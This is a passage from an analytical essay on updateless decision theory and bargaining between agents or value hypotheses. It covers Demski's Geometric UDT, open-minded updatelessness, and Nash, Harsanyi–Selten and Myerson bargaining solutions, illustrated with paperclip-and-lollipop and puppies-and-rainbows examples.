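Matolcsi's cap on utility would help with the version in which the lizards are very unlikely. If Lizard World can never contribute more than its weight, the lizards can't make up for a tiny probability by offering an enormous reward. The cap doesn't help if the agent starts with a 50 per cent weight on Lizard World.

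#### The cost of abandoning the prior

Demski considers a requirement he calls *eventual learning*, under which the agent remains updateless about recent observations but eventually updates on each one. If it updates slowly enough, it can still pay Omega when each mugging uses a new coin. It eventually stops paying if Omega keeps using the same coin.

The standard objection is that this makes the agent inconsistent over time. Suppose Omega will come for 100 weeks and the agent expects to stop paying after ten. Its policy is worth $49,500 by its prior, but paying every week would be worth $495,000, so before the toss it would want to bind itself to keep paying. If A and B had agreed to share resources every week after a single toss, they would have the same reason to bind themselves, because if both stopped once they had updated on the result, each would be insured only until then.

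Demski replies that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would want to stay updateless. If a person can see that a broad prior leads to absurd behaviour, an agent with that prior may see it too and change itself. He also argues that an agent needn't fully trust its prior, since someone can believe that their future opinions will be more accurate than their present ones without knowing what those opinions will be.

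Demski illustrates this with an AI that already has the correct human utility function and needs a prior. Its designers want it to use the human prior, but they have two candidates and don't know which is right. Using one would be disastrous by the standards of the other. The designers would surely want the AI to find out which is correct before relying on either. He thinks people are in the same position, since we are still working out which prior we endorse.

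A commenter replied that this doesn't remove the original trade-off. An adversary might punish any update, including one about which prior is correct, and no general method can separate the safe updates from the unsafe ones. Demski agreed that there was a trade-off but thought an agent could be updateless in some cases and not in others. The objection about consistency still shows that updating has a downside. Whether the agent should accept that downside depends on how far it trusts the prior it uses to calculate the downside.

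### Reopening a bargain

An agent may also discover that its prior left something out. Macé, Clifton and Kollin address this case in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They worry that early AI systems might rush to commit before their rivals do, while still unaware of important possibilities. An agent can't correct such an omission by ordinary updating, because it has no probability to revise for a possibility it has never conceived of.

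They propose that such an agent construct a new prior, using the probabilities it should have assigned at the outset had it known of all the possibilities it can now conceive of. The agent then follows the policy that is best by that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. They call this *open-minded* updatelessness, as opposed to the *closed-minded* version, which ignores the discovery and keeps to the old plan.

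Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or keep going. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly. If her policy is never to swerve, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve whenever the other driver keeps going, the predictor keeps going and she gets −1. A crash would give her −10. She decides never to swerve.

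The other driver then keeps going anyway, which Alice had thought impossible. She realises that some drivers might be crazy and never swerve, whatever they predict. If the prior probability of a crazy driver is c, her expected utilities are:

- never swerving: −10c
- swerving when the other driver keeps going: −1

She should therefore swerve if c is more than 0.1. If her new prior treats the two kinds of driver as equally likely, never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves. If c is only 0.05, never swerving is worth −0.5, so she keeps going and crashes. She does this even though only a crazy driver would keep going against an Alice who never swerves, because she is still updateless. She has added the possibility of a crazy driver to her prior, but she hasn't updated on the fact that this driver kept going.

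Being open-minded also makes Alice easier to exploit. Suppose c is high enough that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy drivers. A normal predictor can foresee this, so it keeps going to give her the idea, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues also define a version that revises its policy only when doing so wouldn't let others exploit it. They prefer the exploitable version because, under Alice's new prior, she does worse on average by never swerving than by being exploited.

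Suppose A and B have given each party equal weight and agreed to split everything 50/50. A then conceives of C, the party that wants buttons. If A still thinks the parties should have equal weight, each gets a weight of one third, and the best division gives each good 33 units. A can't recover what it has already spent on lollipops, but B gets less from now on. A would say it is keeping the bargain it should have made, but B may never have heard of C and may still be following the old bargain.

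Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set its new prior. One popular suggestion is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities the same. A and B would then keep equal weights, but the rule doesn't determine how much weight to give C. Critics of the rule argue that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

B could exploit this procedure the way the predictor does in Chicken. If B can get A to notice that red and green lollipops have different supporters, a rule that weights each party equally will raise the total for lollipops from 50 units to 67. A could guard against this by counting agents instead of parties, but then B could bring up possible groups of lollipop makers that A had never thought of.

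The possibility of revision also affects whether the original deal is worth making. In the version with the 90/10 coin, suppose B will keep everything if A does, and will share if A shares unless a new idea changes B's mind. Sharing is then better for A only if the chance that B changes its mind is below about 38 per cent. An agent that wants others to rely on it may therefore prefer to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues note that other agents may also find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment.

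New principles could unsettle the bargain even if nobody discovered a new party. Macé and colleagues want agents to be able to revise their priors when they find better rules for setting them. If there are nine copies of A and one of B, and A becomes convinced that weights should go to agents instead of parties, A will think they should have agreed to a 99/1 division instead of 50/50.

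## Can possible values bargain with one another instead of being averaged?

So far, an agent behind a veil over values has had to average over the values it might have, which requires identity weights and a common scale. The Nash bargaining solution needs no common scale, because it multiplies the parties' gains over a disagreement point instead of adding their utilities. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Abram Demski applies it inside a single agent that doesn't know what it values. Each hypothesis about the agent's values counts as a party to the bargain, but only as a term in a formula, with no actual negotiation.

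Demski imagines a superintelligent machine that must learn human values because people can't write them down. Learning sounds like updating, so one might worry that an updateless machine couldn't do it.

### Puppies and rainbows

Suppose the designers are sure that people value either puppies or rainbows, and consider the two equally likely. In rainbow-world, where people value rainbows, a universe full of rainbows has a utility of 100 and a universe full of puppies has 0. In puppy-world, a universe full of puppies has a utility of 90, because puppies are harder to make, and a universe full of rainbows has 0. Within three seconds of starting, the machine can tell which world it is in. The table gives the expected utility of each policy under the prior.

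| Policy | Each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Each cares equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, the best policy is to find out what people value and make it, so the machine learns human values without ever revising its prior.

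In the second column, a rainbow in puppy-world counts for as much as one in rainbow-world, provided the rainbow hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows then has an even chance of being worth 100 + 100 or nothing, for an average of 100. The machine therefore makes rainbows even when it has conclusive evidence that people value puppies. Demski calls such hypotheses *nosy neighbors*, a name he credits to a contributor called Diffractor.

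A utility function can score a world that isn't real. Demski represents a world as a list of which propositions are true, and a utility function as a rule that gives each list a score. The machine's utility function scores a world by its puppies or its rainbows, depending on what people in that world value. The rainbows in rainbow-world don't count toward puppy-world's score, because they aren't in puppy-world.

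But puppy-world may contain facts about rainbow-world. Somebody there might run a detailed simulation of it, or mathematics might contain a good enough description of both worlds. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that evolves by fixed rules, and anyone who cares what happens in it even when no computer is running it already has values of this kind. Omega could also create the effect indirectly, by destroying puppies in puppy-world depending on what the machine would have done in rainbow-world.

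The designers could give all such hypotheses a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may be like this. A commenter on the post suggested giving the machine the sole goal of matching its own output to the values it observes, which would bring back the first column. But if people do care about other worlds, that machine would serve a simplified version of their values.

### Multiplying the gains

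Demski's remedy starts by using the policy of an updateful agent as the disagreement point. Such an agent gives a hypothesis more control as the evidence for it grows. It might do this by maximising expected utility under its revised probabilities, or by *Thompson sampling*, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

For each hypothesis Hᵢ, the gain from a policy π is

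E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, π₀),

where π₀ is the updateful policy and E(u | Hᵢ, π) is the utility to expect from π if Hᵢ is true. The agent chooses the policy with the highest product of these gains.

In the second column of the table, the updateful policy is to make what people turn out to value. It is worth 100 if the rainbow hypothesis is true and 90 if the puppy hypothesis is true. Always making rainbows is worth 200 and 0, so its gains over the updateful policy are +100 and −90, and their product is −9,000. This is lower than the updateful policy's product of zero, so the all-rainbow policy is not chosen over it.

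But no trade can benefit both of these hypotheses. If s is the total share of the two universes that goes into rainbows (from 0 to 2), their gains over the updateful policy are 100(s − 1) and 90(1 − s). The product of these gains is −9,000(s − 1)², which is never above zero, so the agent can do no better than match the updateful policy. It is also indifferent between making what people value and making the opposite, because both give s = 1.

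Trade becomes possible if each world is better suited to making what people there don't value. Suppose rainbow-world can produce 100 rainbows or 180 puppies, puppy-world can produce 200 rainbows or 90 puppies, and each object has a utility of 1 under the hypothesis that it is valuable, whichever world it is in.

| Policy | Rainbows in total | Puppies in total | Gains over the updateful policy | Average utility |
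|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make what people value (updateful) | 100 | 90 | 0, 0 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 300 | 0 | +200, −90 | 150 |
| Always make puppies | 0 | 270 | −100, +180 | 135 |
| Make the opposite (swap) | 200 | 180 | +100, +90 | 190 |

Swapping has the highest product, 9,000, and no mixture of the policies beats it. Both totals double, for the same reason that the paperclip and lollipop makers gained in Ngo's worlds L and P. The result is still strange, because if people turn out to value rainbows, the machine fills their universe with puppies, and they are better off only in that they care about 200 rainbows in a world that never came about.

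Averaging also recommends the swap here, but that depends on the utility scale. If every rainbow had a utility of 2, always making rainbows would average 300 and swapping 290, so averaging would abandon the puppy hypothesis. The Nash solution would still recommend the swap, with gains of 200 and 90, because it doesn't depend on the scale.

The same feature gives an answer to the variant of the counterfactual mugging with 10 paperclips and 1,000 lollipops, where averaging gave opposite answers depending on the scale. Paying is a gain under the lollipop hypothesis and a loss under the paperclip hypothesis, so an agent following Demski's rule refuses on any scale.

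### An honest prior and a fair prior

Except in the degenerate cases below, a policy that maximises the product is Pareto-optimal among the hypotheses, so it also maximises expected utility under some set of weights. Demski calls these weights the *fair prior*. The *honest prior* consists of the probabilities the agent actually assigns, and it determines the disagreement point.

In the swap example, the honest prior is 1/2 for each hypothesis. The fair prior depends on the gains at the policy that maximizes their product. At that policy, no small change can raise one gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other, so the fair prior weights each hypothesis's utility in inverse proportion to its gain. The gains are 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies, which makes the weights 9/19 and 10/19. Under these weights, swapping scores 189.5, either fixed policy scores 142.1, and the updateful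 policy scores 94.7.

If every rainbow had a utility of 2, the fair weights would become 9/29 and 20/29, and the recommended policy would stay the same. The fair prior therefore compensates for the arbitrary units that caused so much trouble for Harsanyi's rule, so it isn't a set of beliefs about which values are correct.

Demski objects that the honest prior might completely ignore the correct hypothesis, no matter how much evidence supports it. The fair prior is meant to prevent this, but sometimes it can do so only together with the disagreement point. In the earlier case with nothing to trade, the fair weights are also 9/19 and 10/19, and every policy scores the same 94.7 under them, so an agent that knew only the fair prior would have no reason to avoid the all-rainbow policy.

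The agent also has to solve the bargain before it can know the fair prior. It therefore can't use the prior's weights to explain why these terms are fair, which was the purpose of identity weights behind the veil.

The proposal is named after geometric rationality, Garrabrant (2022)'s term for techniques that tend to maximise a geometric average or, equivalently, the expected logarithm of some quantity. The geometric average of 100 and 90 is the square root of their product, or about 94.9. The techniques include Nash bargaining, Thompson sampling and Kelly betting, in which a gambler sizes each bet to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Demski calls the connection a bit weak because his agent obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, which geometric rationality in general doesn't.

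In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat competing moral theories as parties to a Nash bargain, and find that the resulting choices violate the independence axiom. For example, a donor could strictly prefer tossing a coin between two equally good charities to giving everything to either one. Demski's agent avoids this inconsistency by choosing only once, among complete policies. Some fixed prior justifies that one choice, but a different set of options could require a different prior.

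### Vetoes, losses and groupings

The product is zero if any hypothesis gains nothing. Suppose the swap example had two more hypotheses, one on which every kitten is worth 1 and another on which every kitten is worth −1. Anything that helps one hurts the other equally, so they can never both gain. Swapping puppies for rainbows leaves both gains at zero, and the product becomes 100 × 90 × 0 × 0 = 0. The agent is now indifferent between the swap and the updateful policy, although swapping would benefit the original two hypotheses and harm none.

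Demski raises this problem too, and says it also arises when two hypotheses are only approximately opposed. In the comments on *Geometric UDT*, he agreed with a commenter that a single conflicting pair is enough to spoil everything. One could leave the kitten hypotheses out of the product and require only that they not lose. That works for one exact pair, but Demski expects machine learning to produce sets of hypotheses so broad that every utility function in them has an exact negative. No policy could then improve on another without making some hypothesis worse off. He suggests looking for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes human values, and bargaining only within it. Someone would first have to decide which values to include, as Ngo does when he refuses to give resources to a pain maximiser.

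Opposition on one issue doesn't have to prevent a deal. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor, Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. One theory favours a fertility charity and the other a contraception charity. Both see some value in a malaria charity. If shares f, c and m of her money go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the two theories value the result at

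10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

Without a deal, each theory directs half the money, the effects of the two charities cancel out, and both theories value the result at zero. The product of the gains simplifies to 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is greatest when all the money goes to the malaria charity. Without that charity, the two theories would be exact opposites and the product could not exceed zero.

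A second defect is that the product of two losses is positive. In the swap example, a machine that made nothing in either world would leave both hypotheses with zero. The gains would be −100 and −90, and their product 9,000, the same as for the swap. The commenter who noticed this problem thought it would be easy to assume away. Bargaining theory already does so by considering only outcomes in which no party does worse than at the disagreement point.

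That restriction gives every hypothesis a veto, however improbable. For instance, it would not free an agent from Lizard World, because the lizards reward updateful behaviour and any move away from that behaviour would make their hypothesis worse off.

The results also depend on how the agent divides its prior into hypotheses. Suppose two equally likely hypotheses can share a gain of 100 in any proportion. The product of their gains is greatest when each gets 50. If the agent lists one of them, the rainbow hypothesis, twice, its gain g appears twice in the product g · g · (100 − g), which is greatest when g is about 67. Demski therefore suggests raising each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability. The two copies then have exponents of 1/4 each, which add up to the original 1/2, so the split returns to 50/50. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same formula and point out that duplicating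 a hypothesis then doesn't change the result.

These exponents give probable hypotheses more weight even when gains are below 1, because only the ratios between policies matter. Doubling a gain multiplies the product by about 1.07 if the exponent is 0.1 and by about 1.87 if it is 0.9, whatever the gain's initial size. The commenter who noticed the problem with two losses had worried that improbable hypotheses would get more weight when gains are below 1, because 0.5 to the power of 0.1 is larger than 0.5 to the power of 0.9.

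Weighting doesn't help if the agent lumps different values together, so the puppy hypothesis is protected only if somebody has listed it separately. If a single hypothesis contains all the possibilities, the product has only one factor, the average gain over the updateful policy. In the case where both worlds matter, always making rainbows raises the average from 95 to 100, so the machine goes back to making only rainbows.

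Another question is how many decisions to bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who finds two moral theories equally plausible and must decide both whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless support or work against human extinction. Under each theory, one decision matters much more than the other.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund work on extinction | +10, −10 | +9, +9 |
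| Fund homeless support | −9, −9 | −10, +10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, they settle on a fair coin toss both times, which is worth an average of zero to each theory. If they bargain over both together, each can get its preferred option on the decision that matters most to it, and both get 9. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this dependence on grouping against bargaining, since nobody can take all of life's decisions at once and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. An updateless agent in principle has a natural grouping, because it already chooses one policy for everything, but in practice it would face the same difficulty.

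### Was averaging right all along?

The main objection in the comments was that the all-rainbow policy isn't a mistake. If both worlds matter equally under both hypotheses, the machine has no reason to find out which world it is in and should make whatever is easier to produce. The commenter suspected that the result seems wrong because people want to follow a good process for working out their values, rather than having 50/50 uncertainty about some ideal of rightness. A machine that followed that process wouldn't average possible values at all.

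Demski replied that if "50 per cent puppies, 50 per cent rainbows" is the best description of what people want, the machine should maximise rainbows. But if it describes people's uncertainty about their true values, the best outcome for them is the one that satisfies whichever values are true. He argued that his rule comes close to that outcome, assuming the machine learns values well.

The commenter asked whether this distinction still holds if the hypotheses also care about both worlds. Demski thought the objection amounted to insisting on expected utility under an explicit model even when another option is provably better by one's true values, whatever they are. He compared his approach to frequentist statistics, which looks for guarantees that apply no matter what is true.

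Demski's rule is guaranteed to do at least as well as the updateful policy, whatever people value. It has no such guarantee over averaging. In the example with nothing to trade, averaging means always making rainbows, which is worth 200 if people value rainbows and 0 if they value puppies. Demski's rule is worth 100 and 90 in those cases. Neither policy is better in both cases, so the argument can't show that averaging is a mistake.

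The example can show that averaging is risky. Demski calls the all-rainbow policy an avoidable catastrophe if people love puppies, yet the choice between all rainbows and all puppies depends on a utility of 100 against 90. If the designers had assigned puppies 110, the machine would have made only puppies. People who don't trust their utility scale that far have a reason to want a minimum for each hypothesis. Demski also seemed to accept part of the objection in an earlier draft that he added to his reply, since the usual argument for making a machine's values depend on ours assumes that we don't care about other worlds.

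Philosophers who study moral uncertainty also disagree about whether to bargain or average. Kaczmarek and colleagues favour bargaining, partly because averaging can be extreme. In one of their examples, a donor has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which deworming is five times as valuable as soup kitchens, and 40 per cent credence in a theory that reverses the ratio. Averaging sends every dollar to deworming, whereas their approach divides the money 60/40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a version of averaging that puts the theories on one scale by equalising how widely their scores vary. One of their reasons is that bargaining favours compromise in a peculiar way. If both charities have constant returns, the Nash solution ranks splitting the money equally with tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which charity gets all of it. People who like to split their donations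 would probably disagree.

### From one agent's values to several agents

In Demski's proposal, one machine carries out every hypothesis's side of the bargain, so no side can benefit from the deal and then break it. A and B, the paperclip and lollipop makers, have no such guarantee. They can use the product formula to choose which deal to aim for, but each still needs a reason to expect the other to keep it.

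The disagreement point also means something different for moral theories than for separate agents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that no obvious fact determines what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so a theorist can choose whichever starting point gives sensible results. They consider giving each theory the worst outcome it could face, or picking a theory at random and letting it decide everything. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead give each theory a share of the donor's resources equal to the donor's credence in it. Between separate agents, the disagreement point is what each would actually do without a deal, which depends on their strength.

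Suppose A and B in the original 90/10 example bargain before they know which of them will be strong. The table shows the Nash solution for different probabilities that A will be strong. The last column gives the weight on A that would make an averaging agent choose the same division.

| Chance that A is strong | Guaranteed units as good as no deal, A / B | Nash division, A / B | Matching weight on A |
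|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 / 40 | 50 / 50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 62.5 / 22.5 | 70 / 30 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 78 / 14 | 82 / 18 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 0.75 |

The last column is what Demski would call the fair prior. It favours A more as A's expected strength grows, although the value of paperclips and lollipops has not changed. "Fair" here means fair relative to what each party could have had without an agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that a party with little to gain from agreement has the stronger bargaining position.

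Demski has a good reason to accept this inside one agent. An updateful machine gives the puppy hypothesis more control when the evidence suggests that people value puppies, so the evidence justifies the hypothesis's better starting point. A's 90 units, however, are not evidence that paperclips matter more. Starting both agents from zero, or from 50 units each, would remove A's advantage, and the Nash solution would then always recommend 50/50. But if A is certain to control 90 units, it can still spend all of them on paperclips without anyone's agreement.

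## Why would an agent that knows it is strong keep the bargain?

Once the coin has landed in the 90/10 example, the strong agent gets 9.49 by keeping everything and 7.07 by sharing equally. The weak agent can't make up the difference, because even if it gave all 10 of its units in return, the strong agent would have only 60 units of its own good, worth 7.75. An updateful agent therefore keeps everything.

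An updateless agent may share, because it still judges policies by its prior. Let q be the probability that this prior gave to being strong. If the other agent would have shared in its place, equal sharing is worth √50 however the coin lands, and no deal is worth q√90 + (1 − q)√10. Sharing is better if

7.07 > 3.16 + 6.32q,

which is true when q is below about 0.62. At q = 0.7, the agent would refuse an equal split and want at least 58 of the 100 units. At q = 1, it would give nothing, like A in the earlier version without a coin. The same goes for an agent that somebody builds with 90 units and the knowledge that it has them.

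An updateless agent with an even prior has no difficulty keeping the bargain, since its policy is to keep it. It is harder to say whether a strong agent has any reason to follow such a policy that it would still accept once it knows it is strong.

### Efficient at which stage?

Economists met the same conflict when studying contracts between people with private information. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when welfare is judged (ex ante, interim or ex post) and in whether they account for people's incentives to lie about what they know. An arrangement is efficient at a given stage if no alternative would make someone better off, as judged at that stage, without making someone else worse off.

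Nobody can lie about their strength in the 90/10 example, so only the stage matters.

| | Before the toss | After the toss (strong / weak) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 6.32 each | 9.49 / 3.16 |
| Both share | 7.07 each | 7.07 / 7.07 |

Keeping everything is inefficient before the toss, when both agents prefer sharing, but becomes efficient afterward because any gift would hurt the strong agent. Sharing is efficient at both stages. A critic who calls the strong agent wasteful for keeping everything must be judging from before the toss, and the strong agent can reply that this stage has passed.

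An agent only has to learn its own strength for the deal to collapse. Suppose A and B each toss their own coin for 90 or 10 units. Pooling their units is worthwhile before the tosses, as an earlier calculation showed. But suppose each looks at its own coin before they talk. A strong agent now has 90 units for certain and a weak agent has 10 for certain, so neither faces a risk that the other could insure. No contract can help one of these possible agents without hurting another. (Keeping everything maximises a weighted total in which a strong agent's utility counts three times as much as a weak agent's, so nothing can be better for all of them.)

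Holmstrom and Myerson also give an example in which everybody would vote to abandon an efficient rule once they have their private information. They call a rule *durable* if it can resist such a vote. According to *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen, 2019), interim efficiency and durability coincide when the private information becomes public in time to carry out the contract. Equal sharing is durable because the weak agent would vote against any change. However, durability protects a rule only against unanimous rejection, and the strong agent can spend its own 90 units on paperclips without the weak agent's vote.

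### Information that destroys insurance

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concludes that a community should pay nothing for an outsider to tell everyone in advance which future state will occur. *Social value of homo economicus* (2009), a blog post that quotes the passage, objects that this contradicts common sense. The result is less odd in Hirshleifer's setting, where similar people trade goods they already have, so the news can't help them produce more.

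In the 90/10 example, early news hurts both agents. If they hear the result before they can sign a contract, each expects a utility of 6.32, which is worth 40 guaranteed units. If they sign first, each gets 50. Each would give up as many as 10 units to delay the announcement until after the signing. In Ngo's worlds L and P, the agents need to learn which good is easy to make, but they should still sign before they find out. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford 1985) studies how the limits of contracting depend on whether people commit before or after they receive private information.

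News can also arrive gradually. *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yıldız 2002) models two risk-averse agents who own assets that will pay out on a fixed date, and who learn more about the payments as time passes. Waiting does not harm them directly, but contracts that both would once have accepted become unacceptable to one of them, and by the payment date no trade is possible. The agents foresee this and agree immediately. In wage negotiations, a firm and its workers similarly lose chances to insure each other as they learn more about the labour market. For A and B, the range of mutually acceptable divisions narrows from 20 units at even odds to 7 if news makes A 90 per cent likely to be strong, and to nothing if news makes it certain that A is strong.

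The prompt agreement depends on offers that expire at once. Yıldız shows that if an offer stays open until the news arrives, the other agent will wait and accept only if the news makes the offer attractive. Suppose A offers mutual sharing and leaves the offer open until after the toss. B accepts only if B turns out to be weak. A would then share when strong and get nothing when weak, which is worse for A than no deal, so A never makes the offer.

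A strong agent that first considers joining a fair bargain after learning its strength is in the same position as B with an open offer. If such agents can wait until then to decide, only the weak ones will join.

### Bargaining when the parties know their types

Game theorists have also studied bargains that begin after each party has its private information. They use the word *type* for everything a party privately knows about itself, such as its strength. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten extended the Nash solution to this case in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972). Their solution treats each possible type as a separate party to a Nash bargain and uses the type's probability as its exponent, as Demski suggested doing for hypotheses about values.

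Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, derives a different extension from three axioms. One is, roughly, that if picking a party at random and letting it dictate the terms would be efficient, the solution should be equivalent to doing that.

De Clippel and colleagues compare the two solutions with an example. A laptop maker and a chip supplier must divide their future profit. The supplier knows whether its chip will be old or new, the maker knows whether its other components will be old or new, and each thinks the other is equally likely to have old or new parts. The profit is $12 million with old components, $9 million with new components and an old chip, and $15 million if both are new. The maker is neutral about risk, while the supplier's utility is the square root of its payment.

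| Payment to supplier ($ million) | Old chip, old / new components | New chip, old / new components |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution for each outcome separately | 4 / 3 | 4 / 5 |
| Harsanyi–Selten | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| Myerson | 3.5 / 3.5 | 4.5 / 4.5 |

The maker expects $8 million under every rule, whatever its type. Applying the ordinary Nash solution to each outcome exposes the supplier to a risk that the maker could bear at no cost, so this contract is inefficient at the interim stage. The other two contracts remove that risk. The Harsanyi–Selten solution gives a supplier with a new chip no more than a supplier with an old one, while Myerson's contract gives it more. Before learning which chip it has, a supplier would slightly prefer the Harsanyi–Selten contract, with an expected utility of 2 against 1.996 under Myerson's. Once it knows that it has the new chip, it prefers Myerson's contract,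 with 2.12 against 2. The Harsanyi–Selten solution thus insures a party against its type, even though the parties meet after learning their types.

Actual bargaining probably would not lead there. De Clippel and colleagues model a negotiation in which each side proposes a contract and then either insists on its own terms or is willing to accept the other's. The talks fail if both sides insist, and there is a small risk that they fail if only one does. As that risk shrinks towards zero, and under some technical conditions, any efficient result the game approaches is a Myerson solution. This rules out the Harsanyi–Selten contract in the example, and a supplier that knows it has the better chip gets better terms.

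After the toss, neither solution helps the weak agent in the 90/10 example. Like the ordinary Nash solution, they start from what each type would get without a deal, and no change from there could benefit both agents.

Treutlein adapts the Harsanyi–Selten solution to agents who can't interact. Each player in his model is a separate universe whose type covers its values and resources. The players share a prior over types, but each updates on its own type before working out what a compromise is worth to it. He uses this interim stage because it allows players to have different beliefs, but he leaves open whether they should in principle update on their own type.

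The prior still affects the terms, because a type's exponent is its prior probability. These weights seem reasonable to Treutlein ex ante, since a likelier type can expect to occupy more universes. In one of his examples, types with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 would get 0.75 and 0.25 without cooperation, and about 0.92 and 0.39 under the compromise. Even the more common type gains after learning its type, because players of the other type control other universes and can benefit it there at little loss to themselves.

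Treutlein assumes that players can commit to the compromise and won't change it when they learn more about their circumstances, so the model doesn't cover a player that later finds out it is stronger than it thought.

### Promises made before the toss

If A and B sign an enforceable contract before the toss, the strong agent has an ordinary reason to comply, provided that the penalty for breaking it lowers its utility by more than 2.42. Without a court, an updateful agent could get the same result by rewriting its own code before the toss so that it will share if strong. Both methods require the agent to exist while the result is still unknown, so an agent that somebody built with 90 units can use neither.

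Demski, Hsia and Rapoport explain in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that an updateless agent shouldn't need commitment devices, because it already does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to. They also prove that an agent that uses its prior to choose its whole policy never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself, if its utility depends only on its outward behaviour. This is because any policy that includes self-modification produces the same behaviour as some policy without it, so the two are equally good.

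So a strong updateless agent won't rewrite itself into one that keeps everything. But the theorem measures the gain from rewriting by the agent's prior, the same standard that made sharing look best in the first place. By an updateful agent's standard, a strong agent that could still rewrite itself would gain 2.42 by doing so. Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for a different reason. One calculation selects the entire policy, so the earlier agent has no separate later decision to trust. They prove similar results for agents that choose one act at a time, but those results need much stronger assumptions about how well the agent's choices fit together.

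They also suggest thinking of an updateless agent as a utilitarian about its own possible selves. Strong A gives up 2.42 so that weak A would have gained 3.91. This makes the policy easier to understand, but a critic will object that weak A never exists if the coin landed heads. People often make sacrifices for their future selves, but those selves will be around to benefit.

### Being predicted

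B's predictions give A a reason to be the kind of agent that shares. But an updateful A no longer has that reason after the toss, because B's gift would have come in the outcome that did not occur.

Even for an updateless agent, how strong this reason is depends on how the predictor reasons. Demski and colleagues show this with a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and offers $100 on tails, using a coin of unknown bias, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If Omega rewards agents who would pay after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers how often the agent would pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen, the agent should ignore the evidence and pay as if the coin were fair.

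The same applies if A and B watch practice tosses of the coin that will determine their strength. If B considers only what a strong A would do after those particular tosses, A should share equally only if the tosses put its chance of being strong below 62 per cent. If B considers how often a strong A would share across all the practice tosses they might have seen, A should share even when the actual tosses made it 90 per cent likely to be strong. A needs to ignore only the information that B's prediction ignores. If B uses the knowledge that A is strong to make its prediction, A gains nothing by ignoring it.

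Weak parties have more influence when the strong need their consent. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, a forum post, discusses a game in which Adam proposes how to split $100 and Becky accepts or rejects his proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. The post argues that people should act as if they had already made the best commitments for both roles, which are to offer $50 as Adam and to refuse anything less as Becky. One commenter suggests that Becky could instead reject low offers just often enough to make them unprofitable for Adam. For instance, if he offers $20 and she accepts with a probability below 62.5 per cent, he expects less than the $50 he could have had by offering an even split.

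Another commenter points out that the argument does not apply if Adam is a simple machine that always offers 5 per cent. Becky should then accept, even if she is updateless, because no policy of hers would change the offer. The argument also does not carry over easily to the 90/10 example. Adam has a selfish reason to be fair, even though he knows that he is Adam when he makes his offer, because Becky can reject it. The weak agent cannot veto how the strong agent spends its 90 units.

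### A contract that nobody made

A defender of the bargain might say that a rational agent should stand by any policy it would have chosen in advance, whether or not it had the chance. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this form in his 1973 essay on Rawls's original position, arguing that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose that on Monday, not knowing the value of a painting he owned, Dworkin would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to on Monday.

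A strong agent is like the owner of the painting. Equal sharing was in the agent's interest before the toss, but that doesn't mean it promised anything. The analogy is closer if we add that the buyer would have paid $100 even if the painting had been worthless. Selling for a fixed price would then have insured the owner against owning a worthless painting, much as sharing insures A against being weak. This insurance makes the hypothetical deal more attractive in advance, but still gives the buyer no claim to the painting on Wednesday.

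Dworkin allowed that asking what people would have agreed to can help show that an arrangement is fair. Fairness would then be the reason to comply, and the hypothetical agreement would only be evidence of it. That may persuade a person who cares about fairness, but not a paperclip maximiser, which cares only about paperclips.

Updateless decision theory can avoid the objection because its explanation doesn't depend on A owing B anything. On this theory, A shares because sharing is part of the policy that has the highest expected utility under A's prior. The dispute is then over whether A should still use that prior. A's defenders can say that agents who share do better on average, 7.07 against 6.32. An updateful agent can reply that this average includes an outcome that A knows didn't happen. Each side is right given the probabilities it uses, so neither calculation can settle which probabilities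 a strong agent should use.

### Bargaining from actual positions

The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), rejects the veil for bargaining. He argues that people have reason to comply with a bargain only if they benefit from it given their actual abilities and circumstances. They have no such reason to comply with a principle that would appeal to them only if they didn't know who they were.

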